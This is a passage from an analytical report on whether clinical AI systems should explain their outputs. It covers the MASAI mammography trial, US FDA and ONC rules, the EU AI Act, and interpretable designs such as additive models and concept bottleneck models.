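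None of this applies to interpretable models, and Babic and colleagues would even require one in some cases, such as when a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Fairness then requires clear rules known in advance, and they would give up some accuracy for that. Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations but would replace the opaque model wherever possible, while Babic and colleagues would usually keep it and test it in a trial. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also favour testing, and propose that qualified experts certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their criticism also excludes interpretable models.

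Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 for rigorous validation in place of explanations for individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of their reasoning, explanation methods can help examine a model in general, but users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition. In a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi had similarly recommended using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias. She thought doctors at the bedside need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

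Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. A patient's glucose level and body mass index have clear meanings, so a clinician can consider whether they are sensible reasons for the output. This answers only part of the objection, because high glucose could be a sensible reason without being the model's actual one.

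Their article answers seven criticisms. Several are practical: the methods can be wrong, users are biased, no objective measure of a good explanation exists, and no single explanation suits everyone. Cinà and colleagues accept much of this but expect better methods, research and training to help. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to abandon significance tests. But a p-value has an exact definition that a statistician can check, and explanations have no comparable standard. The replies are good arguments for continuing the research but much weaker ones for requiring today's methods in hospitals.

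Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive when they call the choice between trials and explanations a false dichotomy. A hospital can demand a thorough evaluation of every system and decide separately which ones need explanations. They suggest that software that speeds up scan reconstruction might not need any, whereas a tool that predicts complications might, if clinicians have to evaluate the reasons for the risk. The two decisions still affect each other, because an explanation can change how clinicians use a system. If a hospital adds one after the trial, the trial's results may no longer apply.

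### Can a less accurate model help patients more?

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate model could lead to worse care than a less accurate one that clinicians understand and use well. They reason that patients benefit from the decisions clinicians make with a model, and that clinicians may ignore or misread a model they don't understand. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is most common among people who have expertise in the task, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

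The formula for review shows how a less accurate model could lead to more correct decisions. Suppose an opaque model is right for 90 of 100 patients, and reviewers wrongly change 5% of its correct outputs and fix 30% of its errors, leaving 88.5 correct decisions. If an interpretable model is right for only 88 patients, but reviewers wrongly change 3% of its correct outputs and fix half of its errors, the total is about 91. But if seeing the model's reasons made reviewers too trusting, and they fixed only 10% of its errors, the total would fall below 87. Which model leads to more correct decisions therefore depends on how reviewers behave, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the less accurate model may do better in some cases.

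Some evidence suggests that reviewers may not behave as they would have to for the argument to hold. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see how a model weighed its inputs. Clinicians may also be influenced by a system they distrust. In Ghassemi's own research, experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI system, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it influenced those of novices.

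Hatherley and colleagues also argue that developers should consider clinicians' preference for interpretable systems, even if it is only a prejudice, because a system nobody uses can't help anyone. This is sensible commercial advice, but a hospital could also try to change the preference by showing clinicians good trial results. Clinicians' needs also depend on what they think a system is for. In a study Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted the system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would examine anyway, and did not think it had to be very accurate.

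Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem only insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. He compares post hoc explanation, reliance on a proven record and interpretability by design, and considers the last the most promising.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

London's argument matters most if interpretable models are usually less accurate. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) stated in 2016 that there is an "inherent tension" between accuracy and interpretability, and that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data, where each input, such as age or blood pressure, already has a meaning.

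For data of this kind, the available evidence mostly supports Rudin. In the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, the readable additive model did slightly better than either opaque method. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to interpret as conventional clinical scores. Even Babic and colleagues accept that complex models don't do much better when the data are fairly structured.

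Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy, because developers who understand their results can process the data better next time. For example, they could correct flaws such as the heart rates recorded as zero in the pneumonia data. Accuracy still depends on which interpretable model is chosen. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression did much worse than the neural networks, a considerable loss for patients if the networks' extra accuracy was real. One of the later additive models might have avoided most of that loss.

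Interpretable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a readable sum of pixel values would not help anyone. Babic and colleagues expect a requirement for explanations to reduce accuracy in image recognition and genetic analysis, though they give no measurements. Rudin and Joanna Radin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, counter that several research teams have built interpretability constraints into image networks without losing much accuracy. Such a network may show a clinician which features it compared, but nobody can follow how it extracted them from the pixels as they could follow a points score. Besides losing a little accuracy, these networks may therefore offer a weaker kind of interpretability.

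Rudin and Radin would allow an opaque model in a high-stakes decision only if its developers had shown that no interpretable model could be as accurate. Nobody can prove that for every possible model, but a hospital could ask for a comparison with a good interpretable model on the same test patients. The comparison would be fairly easy for a model that uses laboratory values and vital signs, but for a mammography system it could require a new research project, and the hospital would have to decide how to use the opaque system safely in the meantime.

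### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence from patients for a system that does not explain its outputs comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by the AI system Transpara.

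Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain how the radiologists used the system. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see this score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas and scored each one, without showing why it looked suspicious. The radiologists were told to display these marks and their scores only at the end of their own reading, and to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

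Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the earlier results from Hernström and colleagues.

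| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) attributes this reduction to the AI system. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure,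 and it narrowly met that standard.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other additional cancers may be early ones that the next round of screening would have found. Some may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

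The trial has not shown that AI-supported screening saves lives. Its senior author, Kristina Lång, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, but a surrogate is still indirect evidence. In the Science Media Centre article, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial did not record race or ethnicity or assess cost-effectiveness. A programme that already uses one radiologist per mammogram would have no second reading to save.

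Trial results may also not apply to later versions of the software. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its final results appeared in January 2026. The FDA had cleared a newer version in December 2024, according to Medical Device Network. A hospital that buys the newer version has to assume that it works at least as well or look for separate evidence that it does.

MASAI is strong evidence that clinicians can sometimes use an AI system safely without being given its reasons. It can't show whether reasons would have helped, because no group of radiologists received them. It also tested the scores, the marks, the change from two readers to one and the recall instructions together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

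The radiologists could also look at each spot Transpara marked and judge for themselves whether it might be cancer. Many reviewers have no such direct check. In one case that Hernström and colleagues show, the mark surrounds a small mass with spiky edges that turned out to be a 5 mm invasive cancer. A physician who receives a sepsis warning has no single place to look, and the patient's condition may not yet confirm or refute the warning. MASAI therefore supports relying on tested performance mainly where reviewers can check the output against evidence in front of them.

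Even in MASAI, this check worked better for high scores than for low ones. According to Medical Device Network, the researchers thought that knowing the score gave radiologists a "beneficial bias", making them less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk examinations and less likely to miss cancers in high-risk ones. But when a woman with cancer scored 7 or below, the same bias could make the radiologist more likely to miss the cancer. Only one radiologist read her mammogram, with a low score and no marks to check. The trial's overall results include such cases, but the radiologist could not have used those results to identify which low scores were wrong.

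## What do regulators and accrediting bodies ask for?

In the MASAI trial, radiologists could check the AI system's marks for themselves. Under US law, whether clinicians can independently check a system's recommendations helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to let users interpret the outputs, but neither law forbids opaque models.

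### The US rule on decision support

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians with prevention, diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which software qualifies. The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the corrected version. Software escapes regulation as a device only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

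1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
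4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software failing any of the four criteria is "device" decision support, which the FDA regulates. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers may find other ways to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA's broad definition of a health professional depends on a licence, registration or certification, and includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists. It can therefore cover people who have no authority to overrule an output, and so are not qualified reviewers as this report uses the term.

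The first criterion makes all software that analyses medical images a device, including software for X-rays, pathology slides and photographs of skin. Only the type of input matters, so the Michigan pneumonia model would be a device even if it came with a perfectly faithful explanation of every output. Software that reads the radiologist's written report on the same X-ray could be exempt from regulation, because the report counts as medical information. Similarly, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

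### What counts as a reviewable basis

The FDA recommends providing four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. One of its examples is software that uses a COPD patient's age and daily step count to suggest follow-up, such as an office visit, a chest CT or a breathing test. The table lists the information this software gives the clinician.

| What the FDA recommends | What the COPD software provides | What it mainly describes |
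|---|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patients | A stated use that is not urgent, for clinicians with the time and training to assess the underlying studies | The model |
| Required inputs, their relevance and the quality needed | Age, average steps per day, the date of measurement and how the software collects the data | The model and this patient's data |
| A plain-language account of development and validation | A summary of how the algorithm uses age and steps to assess activity, with any validation studies | The model |
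| Patient-specific information, including what is unknown | The patient's averages beside those of similar people, with warnings about missing days or highly variable counts | This output |

The account of development should name the general method, such as AI, and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the patients resemble their own. It should also report validation results and any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. A radiologist in Indiana who read such an account of the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained might have asked why pneumonia was so much more common at one training hospital than at the other. The radiologist might then have doubted the network in general, but would not have learned which of its outputs were wrong.

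For a single output, the FDA wants clinicians to know about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. It also believes they will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. For example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure could show how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. The recommendation is then actually based on the guideline, which the clinician can look up.

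Two other examples in the Innolitics transcript show that whether a program is regulated can depend on what it discloses. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Their calculations could be identical, but the chemotherapy program is not regulated because it provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is regulated as a device.

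The example most relevant to machine learning is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and uses the radiologist's findings rather than the image. The FDA would still treat it as a device because clinicians do not learn exactly which information it considers, how independent and varied the training and test data were, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Feature attribution provides roughly the last of these, a list of key variables.

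The FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion do not include a method for checking that the listed variables produced the output, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could pass. Developers may sometimes need usability testing, but that would only show whether clinicians can understand and use the information. It's also unclear how much developers must disclose about an opaque model. The FDA recommends adequate background information however complex the software is, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

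### Why urgent decisions fail the test

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if it explains its recommendations well. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias because users cannot adequately consider other information.

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information and produces an alert for stroke or sepsis. The Epic sepsis model seems to fit this description. The FDA also intends to enforce device requirements for software that predicts cardiovascular events within 24 hours, but not for otherwise identical software that makes longer-range predictions. The model that Brown and colleagues studied also makes predictions 24 hours ahead, so it would probably be a device too.

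The boundary is less clear for slower decisions. Covington points out that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical, a question open since its 2022 guidance. The FDA's examples help only a little. The agency treats predicting a hospital stay for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, without giving a time limit, but not estimating the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant to help plan the operation. A model that helps decide whether a pneumonia patient can go home falls somewhere between these examples.

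The FDA's 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent uses under the third criterion, which concerns the professional's judgment. The version of 6 January 2026 moved it to the fourth, but some of the old wording remained, perhaps by oversight, according to an article in the National Law Review. On 29 January, the FDA deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages to match the change. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged. The move still makes the reasoning clearer, because it treats time as part of a clinician's ability to review an output.

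### The regulator's review in place of the clinician's

When a clinician cannot check the basis for a recommendation, US law relies on FDA oversight instead. A company can still sell an opaque model, but the model generally has to meet the requirements for medical devices. The FDA may choose not to enforce those requirements for some low-risk software.

The FDA considers evidence about the device as a whole, usually before hospitals buy it, so its review is more like a model audit and can't replace case review. It might establish how often a sepsis model gives false alarms, but not whether a particular alert is false. FDA clearance also doesn't necessarily show how clinicians perform with the device, because the most common route to clearance does not usually require a clinical trial.

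The rule therefore gives developers a reason to explain their software mainly when the decision is not urgent and the software does not analyse images or signals. Developers of X-ray models and sepsis alerts cannot avoid regulation by adding explanations. They might still provide explanations to satisfy customers or support an application to the FDA, but a hospital cannot assume that a regulated device explains its output better than an unregulated one.

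### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have interpretable outputs before they can be sold, whereas US law uses interpretability as a criterion for exempting software. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers many diagnostic systems, including those that analyse images.

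Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation or person, such as a hospital, that uses the system under its own authority. The maker has to supply instructions with information about the model, including its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

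Two other items in the instructions come closer to the reasons for a single output, but both are required only "where applicable". One describes the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and the other is information that helps deployers interpret that output. A strict reading of Article 13 could require a reason for each output, while a looser one might only require telling physicians that "pneumonia, 82%" estimates how other physicians would label the case and is less reliable for certain patients. The article does not prescribe a method, such as heat maps or feature attribution, and it has no explicit test of faithfulness.

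Article 14 concerns human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate, do the following:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

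Article 26 adds that deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the definition of a qualified reviewer. Together, the two articles require that reviewers have the means to reject an output, but they do not guarantee that reviewers will recognise which outputs to reject. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, and the experiments discussed later test whether explanations help.

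Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it covers only some medical uses. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare services. Annex III does not list diagnostic systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so if a hospital used one to diagnose the 71-year-old man, Article 86 would not entitle him to an explanation.

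Even where the right applies, the hospital has to explain only the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, not the model's calculation. The patient receives this explanation after the decision, so it cannot help a clinician check the output beforehand.

### When the EU rules will apply

None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. AI systems covered by the EU's medical device regulations have until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Annex III uses, such as emergency triage, must comply by 2 December 2027.

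Another change, moving the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product, could prevent Articles 13 and 14 from ever applying directly to most medical devices. The European Parliament wanted this change in the Omnibus negotiations, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act and the device regulations to apply in parallel. The Council's position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, an industry association. The association now sees the revision of the device regulations as its main chance to change that outcome.

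The European Commission proposed that revision in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes it as making the device regulations the primary framework for medical AI. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that products in Section B do not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission adopts a further act that applies specific ones to them.

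The proposal does not change current law, but if the EU adopts it in this form before August 2028, a chest X-ray system might never have to meet Article 13 unless the Commission chooses to apply that article. A hospital that wants interpretable outputs would be unwise to rely on the AI Act for them.

### The US label for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the requirements for certified electronic record software in the US. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and 99% of them reported having it in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's requirements can therefore affect almost every hospital, whether or not the FDA regulates a particular tool.

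From January 2025, an ONC rule called HTI-1 required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software had to make a plain-language description available on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. The attributes described the tool in general and did not explain any individual patient's score.

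ONC has abolished the requirement through a rule called HTI-5, proposed in December 2025 and published in final form on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, certified software no longer has to provide source attributes, and developers no longer have to meet the rule's risk management requirements for predictive tools. In the proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. For the final rule, ONC also relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

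It is believable that clinicians ignored the label, since a physician with a deteriorating patient has little reason to read about a model's funding or training data. But the label was probably more useful to the people who decide whether to buy a tool, and low use by clinicians is weak evidence about whether those buyers used it. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that the change shifts the work of vetting AI to them. ONC may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that would bring back any transparency requirements.

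Some of this information is still available in other ways. A developer that wants to meet the FDA's fourth criterion still has good reason to describe a tool's intended use, inputs, training data and validation, because the FDA recommends doing so. According to the National Law Review, developers may also have continuing duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws. A hospital can also ask for the former source attributes when it buys a tool, but it will have to negotiate for them because certification no longer guarantees them.

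### Accreditation and transparency guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI, together with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The seven elements of the guidance are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

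Nearly all of this concerns the governance programme or the model's behaviour across many patients. Quality monitoring could show that a sepsis model has started to miss more cases, and training could teach clinicians where it tends to fail. A hospital could follow all seven elements and still use a model that gives no reasons for its outputs. Assessing risk and bias also depends on information from the developer, which some hospitals will find harder to get without the source attributes.

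The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) come closer to asking for reasons in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles from June 2024. They define transparency as the clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached an output or the basis for a decision. They also want information to suit its audience and appear when users need it, for example as an on-screen warning during use.

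The condition "when available" matters most for opaque models. Their makers may have only a post hoc explanation, or none, and the principles do not require them to build a different model.

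## Which models give their reasons in clinical terms?

A hospital can buy a system designed to give a reason with every output. Point scores and additive models add up a contribution from each input. Concept bottleneck models first predict findings that a clinician would recognise, such as a mass, and then use those findings to predict the diagnosis. Prototype models compare the patient with reference cases, and similar-case retrieval adds similar past cases to the output of an opaque model. These designs differ in how much of the calculation a clinician can follow.

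### Point scores and additive models

A generalised additive model starts from a baseline and adds one contribution for each input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is the baseline, x₁ is the first input, such as age, and f₁ is a curve that gives the contribution of every possible age. Developers can add terms for a few pairs of inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), when the effect of one depends on the other. The curves can have any shape and come from the training data. To turn the score into a risk, the model uses a fixed formula, in which e is about 2.718:

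risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the 71-year-old man has pneumonia, and an additive model estimates his risk of dying in hospital. The contributions below are invented.

| Input | His value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −3.0 |
| Age | 71 | +0.6 |
| Breaths per minute | 32 | +0.7 |
| Oxygen saturation | 86% | +0.6 |
| Blood urea | High | +0.5 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 | −0.2 |
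| Age and urea together | 71, high | +0.1 |
| Score | | −0.7 |

A score of −0.7 gives a risk of 33%. The physician can see that fast breathing contributed most, and can check the recorded rate by counting the man's breaths. If the true rate is 18 and the curve gives −0.1 for that value, the score falls to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. The physician can also see whether the model omits a condition the man has, such as advanced cancer, because the table would have no row for it.

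*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the best-known modern version, Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine. Its output is the sum of the contributions, so the list of contributions for one patient shows exactly how the output was calculated, without a separate explanation method.

A point score is a simpler, related model that clinicians can add up by hand. If one point stands for 0.3 in the example, age, breathing, oxygen and urea add two points each, blood pressure subtracts one, and the pair term rounds to zero. The total is seven points, which corresponds to a risk of 29% instead of the unrounded 33%, so rounding loses a little precision.

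Researchers are still developing such scores. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a way to build them automatically, with a score for the risk of hospitalisation with heart failure as one example. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) converts opaque models into nomograms, charts that turn each input into points. Its test case is heart transplantation. If a hospital uses such a chart in place of the opaque model, the chart is the actual calculation. A chart shown beside the opaque model is only a post hoc explanation, and the two can give different results for the same patient.

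### When a readable curve misleads

An additive model can show its full calculation and still mislead clinicians. The asthma rule was one example, because the model had learned the effect of treatment. Correlated inputs cause a different problem.

Urea and creatinine are both waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they usually rise together. Suppose the developers add creatinine to the model above. The data show clearly that patients with failing kidneys die more often, but not how much of the extra risk belongs to each measurement. If two inputs always had the same value x on some common scale, the model could add any curve g to one and subtract it from the other without changing a single output:

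f₁(x) + f₂(x) = [f₁(x) + g(x)] + [f₂(x) − g(x)]

In the old model, the man's urea contributed +0.5. One version of the new model might split this into +0.2 for urea and +0.3 for creatinine, and another into +0.9 for urea and −0.4 for creatinine. His risk is 33% in both, but a physician who reads the second version would conclude that high creatinine protects him.

The two versions give different risks for patients whose urea and creatinine don't rise together. Bleeding in the stomach, for example, can raise urea while creatinine stays normal. For a patient who has such a bleed but otherwise resembles the man, the first version gives a risk of 27% and the second 43%, if normal creatinine contributes nothing to the prediction. The test data may contain too few such patients for the difference to affect the AUROC.

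Correlation also makes faults harder to remove. If developers delete asthma from a pneumonia model and retrain it, the model could assign most of asthma's effect to inhaler prescriptions. The physician cannot detect any of this from one patient's list of contributions, but an auditor can, by retraining the model on different samples of patients and checking whether the curves keep their shape, or by testing it on patients in whom the correlated inputs differ. Developers can also combine the two measurements into one input, or require that predicted risk never falls as creatinine rises.

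### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models do not suit images, because single pixels mean nothing clinically. A concept bottleneck model works around this in two stages. First, a neural network estimates the probability that each item on a list of named findings, or concepts, is present in the image. A second, usually much simpler, calculation then predicts the diagnosis from those findings.

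*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) introduces such a model, XpertCausal, which uses 11 findings and six possible labels, including pneumonia, heart failure and suspected cancer. A radiologist rated the link between each finding and each label as strong, weak or absent. Consolidation, lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, has a strong link to pneumonia and no link to the other labels. Opacities have weak links to pneumonia, heart failure and cancer. During training, the model adjusts the strength of these links but cannot create new ones.

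The model's second stage reasons from disease to finding and then reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule. Take just one disease and one finding, with invented numbers. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, consolidation appears in 5% of X-rays without it, and pneumonia has a 60% chance of producing consolidation by itself. The chance of consolidation in a patient with pneumonia is then:

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.60) = 0.62

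If the first stage reports consolidation, the probability of pneumonia is:

(0.20 × 0.62) / (0.20 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 76%

Suppose the radiologist looks at the X-ray and decides that the white patch is a fold of skin. The radiologist changes consolidation to "absent", and the same rule gives 9%. This kind of correction is the main attraction of the design. A radiologist can accept or reject a named finding, whereas a heat map over the same patch would show only where to look.

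XpertCausal lists the two findings that contributed most to its output. For an X-ray whose written report described a mass near the root of the lung, it listed a mass and an irregular hilum, which is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. A version that learned its links without the radiologist's ratings listed nodular disease and a mass.

Correcting one finding may mean updating others that depend on it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that compares two brain scans to assess whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. If a clinician corrects the tumour's volume on one scan, the model recalculates the percentage change and rechecks whether the tumour meets the criteria for growth or shrinkage.

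Reviewers can follow the calculation only from the findings onward. The network that detects consolidation is as opaque as any other image network, and it could be responding to a side marker or a scanner setting. A radiologist can catch a wrong finding by looking at the image, but won't notice when a finding is right for the wrong reason. The design is most useful to reviewers who can judge the findings themselves, because a physician who can't read a breast ultrasound has no basis for correcting the findings drawn from it.

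### Leaks past the named findings

The diagnosis is supposed to depend only on the findings, but the first stage usually passes on probabilities, which can carry other information. If a network tends to give consolidation a probability of 0.71 on portable X-rays and 0.64 on others, the second stage can use the difference to infer which kind of machine took the image. The clinician sees "consolidation" in both cases. If the clinician corrects the finding to a plain yes or no, that also removes the information about the machine, so the diagnosis can change for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

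Developers can block this leak by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), these models leak little and become accurate once users have corrected many concepts. But they start out far less accurate than the study's own design, which also keeps leakage low, and they improve much more slowly over the first few corrections. Those tests used photographs of birds and other animals. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) describes a cancer model that instead computes its malignancy score as a simple function of six probabilities, one for each feature that radiologists had rated. This design guarantees that the score depends only on those probabilities. Its developers acknowledge that it guarantees faithfulness but not plausibility, so a radiologist may still find the six values unconvincing.

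Other developers deliberately add a side channel from the image to the diagnosis, because the named findings rarely include everything relevant to it. This channel can restore the accuracy lost by relying on those findings alone, but the listed findings are then only part of the reason for the output.

The findings a model uses can also overlap with the definition of the diagnosis. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the records of 1,953 intensive care patients to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). They warn that a concept such as a low ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen may be part of how the label was defined, which makes the model look better than it is. To reduce this problem, they had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the clinical notes, for example about pneumonia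 or heart failure. They report a performance gain of about 10% over existing methods.

They argue that leakage is less likely with these new concepts because physicians wrote the notes independently of the labels. But the expert who labelled the patients had read the same kinds of notes, and one of the questions the language model answered was whether the patient seemed to have ARDS. Part of the gain may therefore come from a concept that nearly repeats the diagnosis. A clinician who saw "clinical impression of ARDS" as the reason for an output of "ARDS" would learn very little from it.

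### Corrections that make the diagnosis worse

Correcting a wrong finding doesn't always improve the diagnosis. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the second stage learns to work with the findings as the network usually gives them, errors included. A clinician who corrects only one finding can create a combination that never appeared in training. For example, suppose a network tends to miss small pleural effusions (fluid around the lung), and the second stage compensates by giving extra weight to an enlarged heart. If a radiologist then adds the missing effusion, the model counts the same evidence twice.

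The team tested this with models that identify 200 bird species from 50 visible features and a side channel. They simulated users who corrected the features one at a time, in 512 random orders. Even in models trained to perform well after all 50 corrections, about 91% of the orders at some point made the average prediction worse than it was with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for harmful steps lowered this to about 51%. Most of the harm was small, and the count includes tiny increases in error. Harm was greater when the named features left out more of what distinguished the species, which is likely in medicine too.

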